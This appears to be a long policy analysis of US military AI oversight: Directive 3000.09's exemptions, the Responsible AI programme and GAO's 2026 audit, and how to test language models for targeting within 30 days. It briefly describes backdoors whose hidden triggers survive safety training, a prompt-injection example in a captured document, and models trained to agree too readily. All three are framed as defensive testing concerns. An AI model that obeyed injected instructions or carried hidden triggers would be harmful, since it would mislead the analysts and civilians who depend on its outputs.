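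When there is an urgent military need, any of the senior officials involved can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The waiver covers the approvals but not the directive's separate chapter on testing, so the drone should still go through realistic trials. Since the defence authorization act for 2026, the department must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of a waiver. Basumallik and colleagues write that this notice must be unclassified and describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it will last.

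It is hard to know how often these reviews happen. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 congressional report stating that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review, and a defence official declined in January 2023 to comment on individual systems. Later that year, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) described months of questions to the department that produced little information. The reviews may be secret, or few weapons may have needed one. Congress may know more than the public, because it has required annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys.

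How the department classifies weapons may also keep the number down. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes weapons that can operate fully autonomously but that the military fields as semi-autonomous, purely as a matter of doctrine and policy. The directive permits this because its definition depends on how the department intends a weapon to work. If the Air Force added a rule that an operator must pick each radar, and removed the mode in which the drone is meant to pick for itself, the drone would no longer need senior review, even if its recognition model stayed the same.

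### Software that recommends targets to an officer

Suppose a headquarters uses that model in software that searches footage for radars and gives an officer a ranked list with confidence levels. The officer approves a target on the list, and an aircraft bombs it.

This software can avoid senior review in two ways. If the department treats it as part of a weapon system, that system is semi-autonomous, because the officer selects the target. The definition of semi-autonomous expressly includes weapon systems that draw an operator's attention to potential targets. If the department instead treats the software as a tool for intelligence or planning, the directive does not apply, because it covers only weapon systems.

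| Imagined system | Approval by senior officials | Directive's rules on testing, displays and training | Directive's legal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that selects its own targets | Before development and before fielding | Apply | Required |
| Target-recommending software, treated as part of a weapon system | Not needed | Apply | Required |
| The same software, treated as a separate tool | Not needed | Do not apply | Not required |

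Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that the directive does not extend to decision-support systems. That is too strong for software that comes as part of a particular weapon, but it is probably true of a headquarters tool that feeds targets to many different aircraft and launchers. The department's general test policy and its Responsible AI programme, which covers far more than weapons, can still apply to such a tool. But the tool avoids the directive's requirement that named senior officials decide whether a commander can exercise judgement over what it produces.

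The exemption makes sense if the officer is a real check, because the drone is then the more dangerous of the two for a single target.

The software could lead to more mistaken attacks than the drone if officers use it to handle many more targets. In a hypothetical example, the shared model is wrong in 2% of cases, so 50 drone attacks would include one mistaken attack on average. If officers reviewed 1,000 of the software's recommendations and caught half of the errors, they would approve about ten of the 20 wrong ones. The result would reverse if the officers were much better at spotting errors or handled far fewer targets. A reviewer would therefore need to know how many errors the officers catch and how many targets they handle before deciding that the software deserves less scrutiny than the drone. If the software is a separate tool, the directive does not require anyone to find out.

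### The British rule and the legal review of weapons

The British Ministry of Defence's internal policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to AI across British defence, whether or not the software counts as a weapon. It would cover the drone, the headquarters software, and even a program that orders spare parts. Senior officers in the different parts of the ministry are responsible for seeing that projects follow its ethical principles, and project teams have to assess the risks. Because the policy's scope is so wide, scrutiny has to vary with the risk. A targeting tool could still get little scrutiny if the people rating it saw it as routine analysis, but they could not exempt it from the policy by saying it was not a weapon.

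Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires states that are party to it to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. They must do this when they study, develop or buy the weapon. Britain is a party to the protocol, and although the United States is not, its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons, including the semi-autonomous ones that are exempt from senior review.

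The words "means or method" could cover software that no one would call a weapon. One can fairly argue that an army that changes how it chooses targets has adopted a new method of warfare. The counterargument is that such software only supplies information, as maps and binoculars do, and that the law already governs the person who orders the strike. This is convincing for a program that displays satellite images, but much weaker for one that selects which forty buildings out of several thousand an officer will consider.

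A review of the whole system can also cover problems that a lawyer advising on one strike would not see. That lawyer has the proposed target and the evidence for it, but not the software's error rate in that type of terrain or any tendency it has to underestimate harm to civilians. However, Article 36 leaves each state to run its own reviews and does not require it to publish them, so outsiders usually cannot tell how thorough the reviews are.

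### Proposals to close the gap

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to cover decision-support systems. Under their proposal, one identifiable person in the chain of command would be accountable for every engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. People would review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting process. The system would keep logs and a readable record of its reasoning, and lawyers would have to review it as a means or method of warfare.

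They would support these rules with more money for testing, purchasing standards that require suppliers to declare where a system's workings are opaque, and training on how the systems fail. The training matters partly because testing can miss some faults. An enemy could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research in which such hidden behaviour persisted through standard safety measures.

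Their list does not include approval by the three senior officials. The legal review would be one compulsory check on the software before use, but people in the targeting process would carry out most of the other duties after fielding. Requiring those people to review every target at every stage could also achieve little if they all see the same software output, as when the Patriot crews had several screens in agreement.

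ARI wants Congress to move the check earlier by making suppliers show that a system meets standards for robustness, oversight and explainability before they receive a contract. Suppliers would record the results, the training data, the known ways the system fails and its proper uses on a standard form called a model card. ARI argues that bad design choices are very hard to undo once units depend on a system and the programme has supporters to defend it. Instructors could also use the list of known failures, which Patriot's trainers did not have, to build exercises.

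*Defining Autonomy* goes furthest, proposing that the Pentagon treat the software that runs a kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The headquarters software could then no longer be called a separate tool. Requiring senior review would also mean changing the exemption for semi-autonomous systems, which would still apply when an officer selects each target.

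The main objection to these reviews is delay, and it is a serious one. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". ARI, which wants tighter rules, accepts that commands receive more data than people can sort through and that software can pick out objects in drone footage much faster than analysts can. An officer who waits a year for a better tool spends that year choosing targets with a worse one, which may also harm civilians. Companies also release new models several times a year. If each version needed the signatures of two under secretaries and the vice chairman, units would always be using old software.

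None of the proposals above would send every decision aid to the same three people, though this would be a strong objection to one that did. The Pentagon could limit review to software that nominates people or objects for attack, and leave out programs that summarise reports or schedule repairs. It could let one approval cover later versions until the targets, the setting or the algorithms change substantially, as it already does for weapons. A review can also save time if developers learn from it what they have to show. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense in 2023 welcomed the revised directive for turning a vague process into one that officials could follow, with a flowchart and a working group to answer questions. The department has disclosed so little about its past reviews that estimates of the delay they cause are mostly guesswork.

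### What Congress has required

Section 1533 of Congress's annual defence authorization act for 2026 tells the department to create a team, led by its chief digital and AI officer, to assess the AI models the department uses. By June 2027 the team must produce a standard framework covering performance, documentation, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The level of assessment is to depend on the risk of the final use, so a model should get more scrutiny when it recommends targets than when it drafts letters. The department has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems.

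This could cover software that Directive 3000.09 misses, because it does not depend on whether the software is a weapon. But a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year in the department. A specialised targeting tool with 60 users could influence hundreds of strikes without counting as major. Basumallik and colleagues make a similar point about powerful systems that only a few people can use, and they note that Congress set no performance thresholds. The elements they list also concern the model and its paperwork, so a framework could include all of them without measuring whether officers notice when the model is wrong.

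NSPM-11 gave the department 120 days to revise its purchasing rules so that it can bring in the most advanced models quickly. That deadline fell in early October 2026, eight months before the assessment framework is due. It is unclear how officials will coordinate the revised rules with the framework.

Lawmakers have pursued stronger rules mainly through the bill for 2027. The version that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would write the directive's review process into law, according to Liang. This would matter because the Pentagon can rewrite a directive without Congress, but not a statute. The committee's version also calls for people to be able to supervise and stop the systems, for records of the data and logic behind target selection, and for a database of failures and near misses. It makes DOT&E responsible for ensuring that systems work in realistic conditions,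 in a year when the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Putting the existing process into law would also preserve its exemptions, unless Congress changed them at the same time. The records and the database could do more to improve oversight of decision aids, if the final wording covers those systems, because auditors could then trace a bad strike back to a recommendation. In a June letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and by systems that recommend targets.

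The House committee approved a less detailed version on 5 June. It told the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind but left most of the detail to the department. In July, *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argued that the proposals in Congress still left important gaps in the protection of civilians.

The House Armed Services Committee released the final bill on 8 December 2026, as Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*. The research and testing title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on DOT&E's deputy directors and on an alternative testing route for certain programmes, but none on the review of autonomous weapons. If negotiators kept the Senate's language, it is in another part of the bill.

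## The Pentagon's Responsible AI programme and its 2026 audit

A headquarters tool that recommends targets may fall outside Directive 3000.09, but the department's Responsible AI programme still covers it. The programme applies to all kinds of AI, from target recognition to office software. Its weakness is that it relies mainly on guidance, which the armed services and defence agencies are supposed to implement themselves. In October 2026 congressional auditors reported that much of the programme was unfinished and that the team running it was understaffed.

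### Principles, tenets and 64 tasks

In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles, under which the department's AI should be:

- responsible, meaning that people use appropriate judgement and care and remain answerable for the AI they develop and use;
- equitable, meaning that the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias;
- traceable, meaning that the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its data sources, methods and documentation;
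- reliable, meaning that each system has well-defined uses and that testers check its safety and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life;
- governable, meaning that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

Nobody could test a system against the principles as written, so in May 2021 the deputy secretary named six areas of work, called tenets, for applying them. The tenets are governance, warfighter trust (which includes testing and training), developing and buying AI, validating requirements, cooperation (with allies, universities and companies), and the workforce. Validating requirements matters most for testers, because it means writing the principles into what the department asks a system to do.

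The *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, published in 2022, divided the tenets into 64 tasks, or "lines of effort", and assigned them to particular offices. According to GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, many of the tasks were meant to produce the tools, processes and resources for applying the principles at each stage of a system's life. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes the guidance and policy. The department's services and agencies, which it calls components, carry out most of the work and find the people and money for it. One of the first tasks they finished was appointing a Responsible AI lead in each component.

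The plan was also meant to speed up the adoption of AI by making people less hesitant to use it. That is reasonable if the hesitation comes from algorithm aversion. But a crew that already trusts its system too much, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, needs to become more hesitant. If officials judge the programme by how fast units adopt AI, they have little reason to look for such crews.

### What a developer has to record

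In developers' work, the principle of traceability produces documents that others can check. In November 2023 CDAO released the RAI Toolkit, a collection of questions, forms and software for project teams. Akin Gump's *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes the toolkit's core as a six-step assessment called SHIELD. CDAO's slides in *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit* list the documents that make a system traceable, including data cards and model cards.

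CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* includes development-stage questions about whether the purchase terms give auditors access to the model and avoid proprietary data formats. The team and its supplier should also have agreed who is accountable if the system goes wrong in use, and budgeted for records, monitoring, retraining and user training. It makes sense to settle these points early, because a service has little power to make a supplier open its files once the contract is signed.

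Suppose the Army buys a model that marks rocket launchers in drone footage. The developer fills in a data card, which records where the training data came from, who collected it and why, who labelled it, and how it has been altered since. In this example, the card shows that all the footage came from two summer exercises in the desert and that contractors with no artillery experience labelled it.

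A tester who reads the card can see two risks. The model was not trained on any images of launchers in snow, and the contractors may have labelled some crane lorries as launchers. The labelling problem is harder to catch, because if the same contractors labelled the test footage, the model would score well by repeating their mistakes.

The developer also completes a model card. CDAO's *Appendix 10. Data and Model Card Templates and Guidance* includes a table of who should supply each part of a data card. CDAO wants readers with different levels of technical knowledge to understand the cards, so both instructors and engineers should be able to use them.

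The last record is a traceability matrix, which links every version of the model to its test results. The launcher model's matrix might begin like this (the figures are invented).

| Version | Training footage | Recall in desert | Recall in snow | Precision in desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Summer exercises | 92% | 54% | 94% |
| 1.1 | Summer exercises and winter footage | 91% | 83% | 81% |

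Version 1.1 raises average recall from 73% to 87%, but it is worse for units in the desert, where 19 of every 100 objects it flags are now something else, compared with six before. Anyone who sees only the average would miss this. Operators who learned on version 1.0 that a flag in the desert is nearly always right would trust the new version too much. Without the matrix, a unit might notice only that the software had started to flag lorries. An engineer who has it can give desert units the old version back, or an instructor can warn them and build exercises around the new errors.

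CDAO also asks teams about likely sources of human error, how they will evaluate operators' performance, and whether they have measured users' "justified confidence" in the system. That phrase is close to calibrated reliance, but the follow-up questions are whether the confidence is at an acceptable level and whether it can be increased. It would be just as useful to ask whether users trust the system too much.

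A team that answered all of these questions honestly would know a lot about its system. But CDAO describes the toolkit as a voluntary process and a self-assessment tool, whereas Britain's JSP 936 makes risk assessment compulsory. Some of the toolkit's questions concern plans, such as whether the team plans to use a traceability matrix, so a team can truthfully answer yes before it has recorded any tests, then export its answers as a PDF.

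### The office in charge

The deputy secretary ordered the creation of CDAO in December 2021 by merging four existing bodies, and it had begun initial operations by February 2022, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2024). The four were the department's main AI centre, its chief data officer, an analytics office and a team of digital specialists.

The new office reported directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* notes that Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary at the time, later said she had wanted an "empowered" CDAO. Reporting at that level helps when the office has to tell the Army or Navy things they may not want to hear.

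In August 2025 the department moved CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering. Some analysts warned that this could bury its work, but Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had helped the office work much more quickly. Both could be right, since an office placed alongside the department's researchers may deliver software faster and still have less influence over a military service that neglects its records.

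CDAO now emphasises delivery in describing its mission. CDAO's *Organization* describes the office's job as accelerating the adoption of data, analytics and AI, and lists "beating bureaucracy" as one of the mission's two parts. The office's new superior, the under secretary for research and engineering, is also one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons before development. The same person therefore both supervises the office that promotes AI and helps decide whether some of the riskiest uses should go ahead. This does not prove a conflict in any particular case, but it gives outside auditors more to check.

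### How GAO carried out the audit

A Senate report on the defence authorisation bill for 2025 asked GAO to review how the department was implementing and overseeing its Responsible AI guidance. GAO worked on the audit from September 2024 and published it on 14 October 2026.

The audit included a survey of ten components. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an article on a website that covers AI, lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Each component answered questions about one AI use, and the ten uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI (software that carries out a series of steps on its own).

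GAO warned that the results do not generalise to the whole department. CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026, and they thought the true total was probably higher. GAO's sample of ten was less than 3% of the reported uses. If GAO had picked the ten at random and found a problem in four, the true share in a large department could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Because the sample was not random, the results support even less certainty than that range implies.

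The survey also ran at an unusual time, from 12 June to 14 August 2025, when the programme's coordinating council was not meeting and CDAO was about to change superiors. It predated the department's January 2026 strategy, which put more weight on speed. GAO's figures on staffing and unfinished tasks are newer, from February and April 2026.

### What the ten components answered

The answers on governance were the most encouraging. Nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps to establish oversight activities. The activities are what matter to users, because a board that exists only in guidance does not stop a faulty model from being used.

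According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four respondents said that no requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets. Testers of those systems therefore had no written requirements to start from when checking them against the tenets.

Testers may still have held the four systems strictly to ordinary requirements for accuracy or speed. A matching requirement does not make the other six safe, since it may be too vague to test.

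Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, while the other seven said someone would. Perhaps the three were the wrong people to ask. But monitoring needs staff, access to data and someone to receive the warnings, and a team normally has to arrange these before fielding the system. If nobody does, a model like version 1.1 above could mislabel lorries for months before anyone counted the errors.

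Six respondents said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said theirs had not. It is unlikely that four military AI systems carried no operational risks. Some may have been too early in development for a full assessment, but an office that has not identified a risk cannot design a test for it or warn operators about it.

Two components described more specific obstacles. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. This is consistent with CDAO's description of the toolkit as available on IL2 and IL5, two computing environments for unclassified information. Much targeting work is classified, so teams building some of the most dangerous systems may be unable to use the toolkit where they keep their data.

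The Air Force said that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. An officer cannot complete a data card for a model if the supplier will not disclose its training data. The Air Force would then have to test the model much more heavily under the conditions of its planned use. Those tests can show that the model fails in snow, for example, but they may not show why, or where else it is likely to fail.

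All of these answers came from officials describing their own projects. To judge whether the systems were safe, GAO would have needed scores on test data that the developers had never seen and figures on how many wrong outputs trained users caught, which a survey of officials cannot supply. An office could keep complete records and still run a poor model, or ignore the toolkit and have an excellent model that operational testers had spent months trying to break. The records still matter because, without them, an outsider would have to repeat the tests to tell which model was good.

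### A council that stopped meeting

GAO's findings about the central programme cover the whole department, so the survey's limits do not apply to them. CDAO records showed that 29 of the 64 tasks were incomplete in April 2026, almost four years after the plan appeared. Naming a Responsible AI lead is much easier than building a way to monitor hundreds of systems, so if the department did the easy tasks first, it had made less progress than 35 finished tasks out of 64 suggests.

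The Responsible AI Working Council, the programme's permanent working-level forum since May 2021, was supposed to help the components with the harder tasks. CDAO officials acknowledged that it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and said other work, including a toolkit for generative AI, had taken priority.

Officials from four components told GAO that in those months they had run into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating tasks from the 2022 plan. The Air Force was building its own governance structure and struggled to find out what other components were doing. The council has since resumed, but it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

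A council of officials in Washington could agree on how components should share reports of failures, though it would not have relayed the warning from Jordan about Patriot's false tracks to Kuwait in time. In its toolkit, CDAO already tells teams to budget for uploading lessons to incident repositories, but these help only if other teams can find and read them.

CDAO was also short of staff. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten Responsible AI posts, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled as of February 2026, a figure also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff while the office was restructuring.

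Three people covering 378 reported AI uses would have 126 each, and a full staff of ten would still have nearly 38 each. Even a full staff could not have examined the department's systems one by one, so it would have been useful mainly for writing guidance, answering questions and noticing when several components had the same problem. The vacancies therefore strongly suggest that the centre lacked capacity, but little can be inferred from them about the quality of any one system, since other people were always going to build and test it.

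### The department's response and the case for the services

GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email. GAO has set no completion date and still lists both recommendations as open.

The charter should be easy. Staffing will be harder, given what CDAO officials had told the auditors about the vacancies, though the department could also meet the need by borrowing specialists or moving duties elsewhere. The department's agreement is little guarantee that it will act, because GAO's earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce were still open in May 2026. GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out those earlier recommendations.

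There is a good argument for leaving most of the work to the services even if CDAO had all the staff it wanted. The Navy knows what its radar operators see in heavy seas, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency knows how its analysts read satellite images. A central official would have to learn these things before judging the AI systems used for that work. The services also control training courses and commanders, so they can change how people use a model as well as the model itself. Requiring a small office to approve every project would also cause delays, and some teams would probably describe their software as something other than AI to avoid review.

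GAO's survey gives this argument some support. Nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies or started to, even though the council was not meeting when GAO surveyed them.

But a service that has paid for a system and promised it to its units will also be reluctant to find faults in it. Local knowledge does not remove this reluctance, as the Army showed when it failed to act on its own Patriot exercises.

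It would be better to leave testing and training with the services and have CDAO check a sample of their records. For the launcher model, the Army would run the tests and keep the matrix. Each year, CDAO would choose a few systems without warning, ask for the matrix and the data card, and check whether operators had heard about the drop in precision. A handful of people could do this if the services were required to hand over their records. The toolkit is currently voluntary, so some services may have no records to hand over.

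Congress has already expanded CDAO's responsibilities by having its chief lead the team that must assess the department's major AI systems. The team can draw on other parts of the department, but the division with the most relevant experience had seven vacant positions at the last count.

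## The January 2026 strategy: testing models on a 30-day deadline

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the department to have the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. Testers can put a new version of a model through an existing test in a month, but that is too little time to design a good test from scratch, which most military uses would require. Seven months earlier, Hegseth had nearly halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing.

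### What the strategy orders

The order is part of an AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), a name the Department of Defense has also used since September 2025. The 30-day rule applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which can summarise reports, draft plans and answer questions. CDAO has to arrange with suppliers for "the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and meeting that deadline becomes a main criterion for buying a model.

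The strategy lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to fielding, along with data sharing, contracting, hiring and security approvals. It creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board cannot waive DOT&E's approval of major programmes' test plans, which the law requires, but it could probably waive the test manual's rules on hiding data from developers and on checking whether users notice unexpected behaviour.

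The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for the board, supervises CDAO and oversees developmental testing. If a tester wanted another month and a programme manager wanted to field the model now, both would be appealing to an official who has been instructed to go faster. The strategy calls for CDAO to measure how quickly it deploys models, how much people use them and how they affect missions, but not their error rates.

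The strategy also requires the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gives officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" wording to AI contracts.

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), also pushes for speed but makes assurance one of its four main policies. Agencies must ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. Testers can use these definitions once somebody has specified the task and the conditions. The memorandum also directs agencies to prevent suppliers from materially changing a system without the government's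 knowledge and approval. This helps testers a good deal, because a test result applies only to the version they tested.

NSPM-11 gave the Secretary of Defense, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard test methods. The deadline fell on 3 October, and it is unclear whether they met it. Some of the methods may stay classified. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) object that the memorandum puts no office in charge of assurance and provides no money for it. They are mostly right, since the memorandum says who should write the methods but not who should run the tests. The 30-day deadline comes from the January strategy, not from NSPM-11 as they claim; the memorandum only says "without delay".

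### The case for moving fast

Delay can keep units on older, worse tools, and much of it has little to do with finding errors. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), Department of Veterans Affairs officials said that a contract can take two years to award, by which time the product is no longer innovative. Army officials said that developing a system for five years and then only maintaining it does not suit AI. Kane and Chaudhry, who want more testing, report that certifying software as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months. A model could be several versions out of date before anyone could use it. A hard deadline at least forces senior officials to find out which office is causing the delay.

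The strategy also describes military AI as a race, and according to NSPM-11, rivals are fielding AI with little regard for human oversight. A force that waits for perfect evidence could face an enemy that plans much faster. This is a good reason to want better models quickly, but it applies only if the new model is better at the military's own tasks, and the department needs tests to know that.

The best argument for speed is that people learn by using things. The strategy wants operators to try software in the field and send comments "within days not years". They will find problems that no tester thought of, and DOT&E plans to use data from early operations in its evaluations. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* gives examples where this should work well, such as drafting contracts and predicting when aircraft will need repairs. A contracting officer can check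 the software's work by reading the draft, and a mechanic can check it by opening the engine. In targeting, a crew may learn only after the strike, or never, that a building contained civilians.

The amount of testing should therefore depend on how much harm an error would do and how soon somebody would notice it. The strategy sets one deadline for every frontier model, but it does not say that a model must be available for every purpose on day 30. CDAO could release a model for drafting letters and keep it out of targeting until it passed a harder test, though the strategy does not require this.

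The department has found the pace difficult. GenAI.mil, its platform for giving chatbots to about three million staff, launched with Google's Gemini for unclassified work. In May 2026, a CDAO official told Federal News Network that more models would arrive "within the next few months".

### Where evaluation has fallen behind

Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers deserved to go, but they object that a waiver removes a rule without giving anyone the ability to test. On 1 May the department went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight, and they say it did not add evaluators to match. If each supplier released a new model every three months, there would be 32 a year, or one every 11 days. If testing each model took 30 days, testers would usually be working on two or three at once, even if they tested each for only one task.

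The two offices that might do the testing, CDAO's Responsible AI division and DOT&E, are short of staff, so the department relies heavily on suppliers' benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions used to score models. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, but Kane and Chaudhry found in August that the department had set up none of them, although the deadlines had passed. The department had also missed its own July date for the first demonstrations of the strategy's priority projects.

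Most usefully, they distinguish security accreditation, which establishes whether a program would endanger the network it runs on, from capability evaluation, which establishes whether it does its job, in which conditions, and how it fails. They would make accreditation quick and provisional, with continuous monitoring afterwards, and keep capability evaluation as a separate requirement that nobody can relax. This addresses much of the case for speed, because the long delays they describe come largely from accreditation and contracting. The Carnegie Endowment also recommends accepting more risk while modernising tests and oversight instead of eliminating them.

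They are less persuasive about how operators will behave. They warn that operators will defer too much to fluent, precise-sounding recommendations, and also that they will bypass a model whose failures nobody has mapped. Both could happen in different units. But judged by the strategy's usage figures, the unit that defers too much would look like a success and the unit that bypasses the model would look like a failure, even though both have misjudged the model.

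### Testing a language model for one military task

A division headquarters might want a language model to read the file on each building proposed as a target and report any sign that civilians use it. The department's manual for operational testing of AI does not cover generative models, so testers would have to adapt it. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced guidance for such models. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (2025), by O'Brien, a former chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center, describes in more detail what to vary in a test.

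The testers start by defining the task. O'Brien recommends breaking a user's job into smaller mental tasks and ranking them by difficulty. Finding a report that mentions a school is easier than deciding which of two contradictory reports to believe, and a model may do well at one and badly at the other. The testers also have to decide what counts as success. If the file contains nothing about who uses the building, the right answer is "I don't know", and a confident "no civilians" is an error. Skipping this step causes problems later. Officials told GAO that the department first funded Maven, its AI targeting programme, without well-defined requirements, and then found that it could not hold suppliers to account.

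Testers next need to build realistic cases. Real files contain bad scans, maps, tables, footnotes and reports that later ones have replaced, and a model that handles clean text may have trouble with all of them. Some questions should contain a false assumption, because training on human ratings can make models too ready to agree. For example, an officer might type "Confirm that the warehouse is empty" when, according to page 14, families are sheltering there. The testers should write their own cases, since a model may have seen a public benchmark and its answers during training. They also need experts to agree on the right answers. Another AI model can quickly mark answers to simple questions, but it also makes mistakes, and O'Brien prefers human experts for summaries and matters of judgement.

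Then the testers measure how well analysts perform without the model, how well the model performs alone, and how well analysts perform with it. If analysts with the model miss exactly the files that the model misses, their review adds nothing. If they miss more than the model does alone, they are probably dismissing correct warnings. The test should use the deadlines and workload of a real headquarters, because an analyst with an hour for each file may catch errors they would miss in five minutes. Tests with many users are feasible. Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* describes a CDAO pilot in which more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three language models for military medicine.

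Testers must try to fool the model before an enemy does. One method is prompt injection, hiding an instruction in text that the model will read. A captured document might contain an instruction to ignore all earlier reports about a certain street. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) puts realistic adversaries in the last layer of testing, after checks on the model alone and on the model inside its wider system. By that stage, testers can see whether a trick that fools the model also fools the analyst.

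Testers have to repeat much of this testing after each update. O'Brien notes that small changes to a system can noticeably alter its performance, and recommends keeping the system fixed during a test and running the same test on the next version. The first round is expensive, but testers can reuse its design.

### How many cases are enough

The headquarters might require that the model miss fewer than 1% of the files that contain signs of civilian use. Testers can calculate how many of these files in a row the model would have to catch to give convincing evidence that it meets this requirement, though a sample can never prove it.

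If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the chance of getting one file right would be 0.99, and the chance of getting *n* files right in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a perfect run must have no more than a 5% chance of happening by luck:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1.

The model therefore needs 299 files without a miss. One miss raises the requirement to 473 files, and two raise it to 628. A claim that the rate is below 0.1% would require 2,995 files without a miss.

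These files must all contain signs of civilian use. If only half of the test files do, the testers need about 600 in total. They also need files without such signs, because a model that raised an alarm on every file would otherwise get a perfect score.

Requiring 299 files without a miss can also reject good models. A model that misses one file in 200 on average, half the allowed rate, would pass only about 22% of the time. Testers can reject fewer good models by planning a larger test that allows a few misses.

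The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and interchangeable, as O'Brien points out. Earlier questions can affect later answers if they remain in the model's working memory, so testers should clear it before each question. Questions that are near-copies of each other also violate the assumption. If 300 questions came from only 30 files, and the model either understood a file or did not, the test would be equivalent to only about 30 independent trials. Thirty trials without an error support only a claim that the error rate is below about 10%.

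### What fits into 30 days

A computer can run a model on 299 files in a day, but analysts spending 20 minutes on each file would need about 100 hours. Five analysts working six hours a day would finish in a little over three days. But a result from one type of city or one language may not hold in another, and repeating the test in ten different settings would take the same five analysts 33 days.

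The table gives rough guesses for the headquarters example, based on the assumption that the testers already have security clearances and a secure network. That is a large assumption, since Kane and Chaudhry say a clearance alone can take most of a year.

| Work | First test for this task | New version, same task |
|---|---|---|
| Define the task and the errors | Weeks | Already done |
| Collect files and agree on the right answers | Months | Days, to add fresh files |
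| Run the model alone | Days | Days |
| Test analysts with the model | Weeks | One or two weeks |
| Try to deceive the model | Weeks | About a week, if nothing new turns up |
| See how analysts' habits change with long use | Months | Months |

A 30-day deadline is therefore reasonable for updating a model if a demanding test for it already exists. For a new task, the deadline would mean using the supplier's benchmarks or skipping most of the work with users. Even a well-prepared 30-day test cannot show whether analysts stop reading the files after six months of correct answers, so the headquarters would have to keep adding unannounced test cases after fielding the model.

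One way to prepare is to test models repeatedly over time. Officials at the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, told GAO that they run leading models through the same set of tests over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their higher prices. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes continuous benchmarking for defence. This would help most if the benchmarks included realistic files and users.

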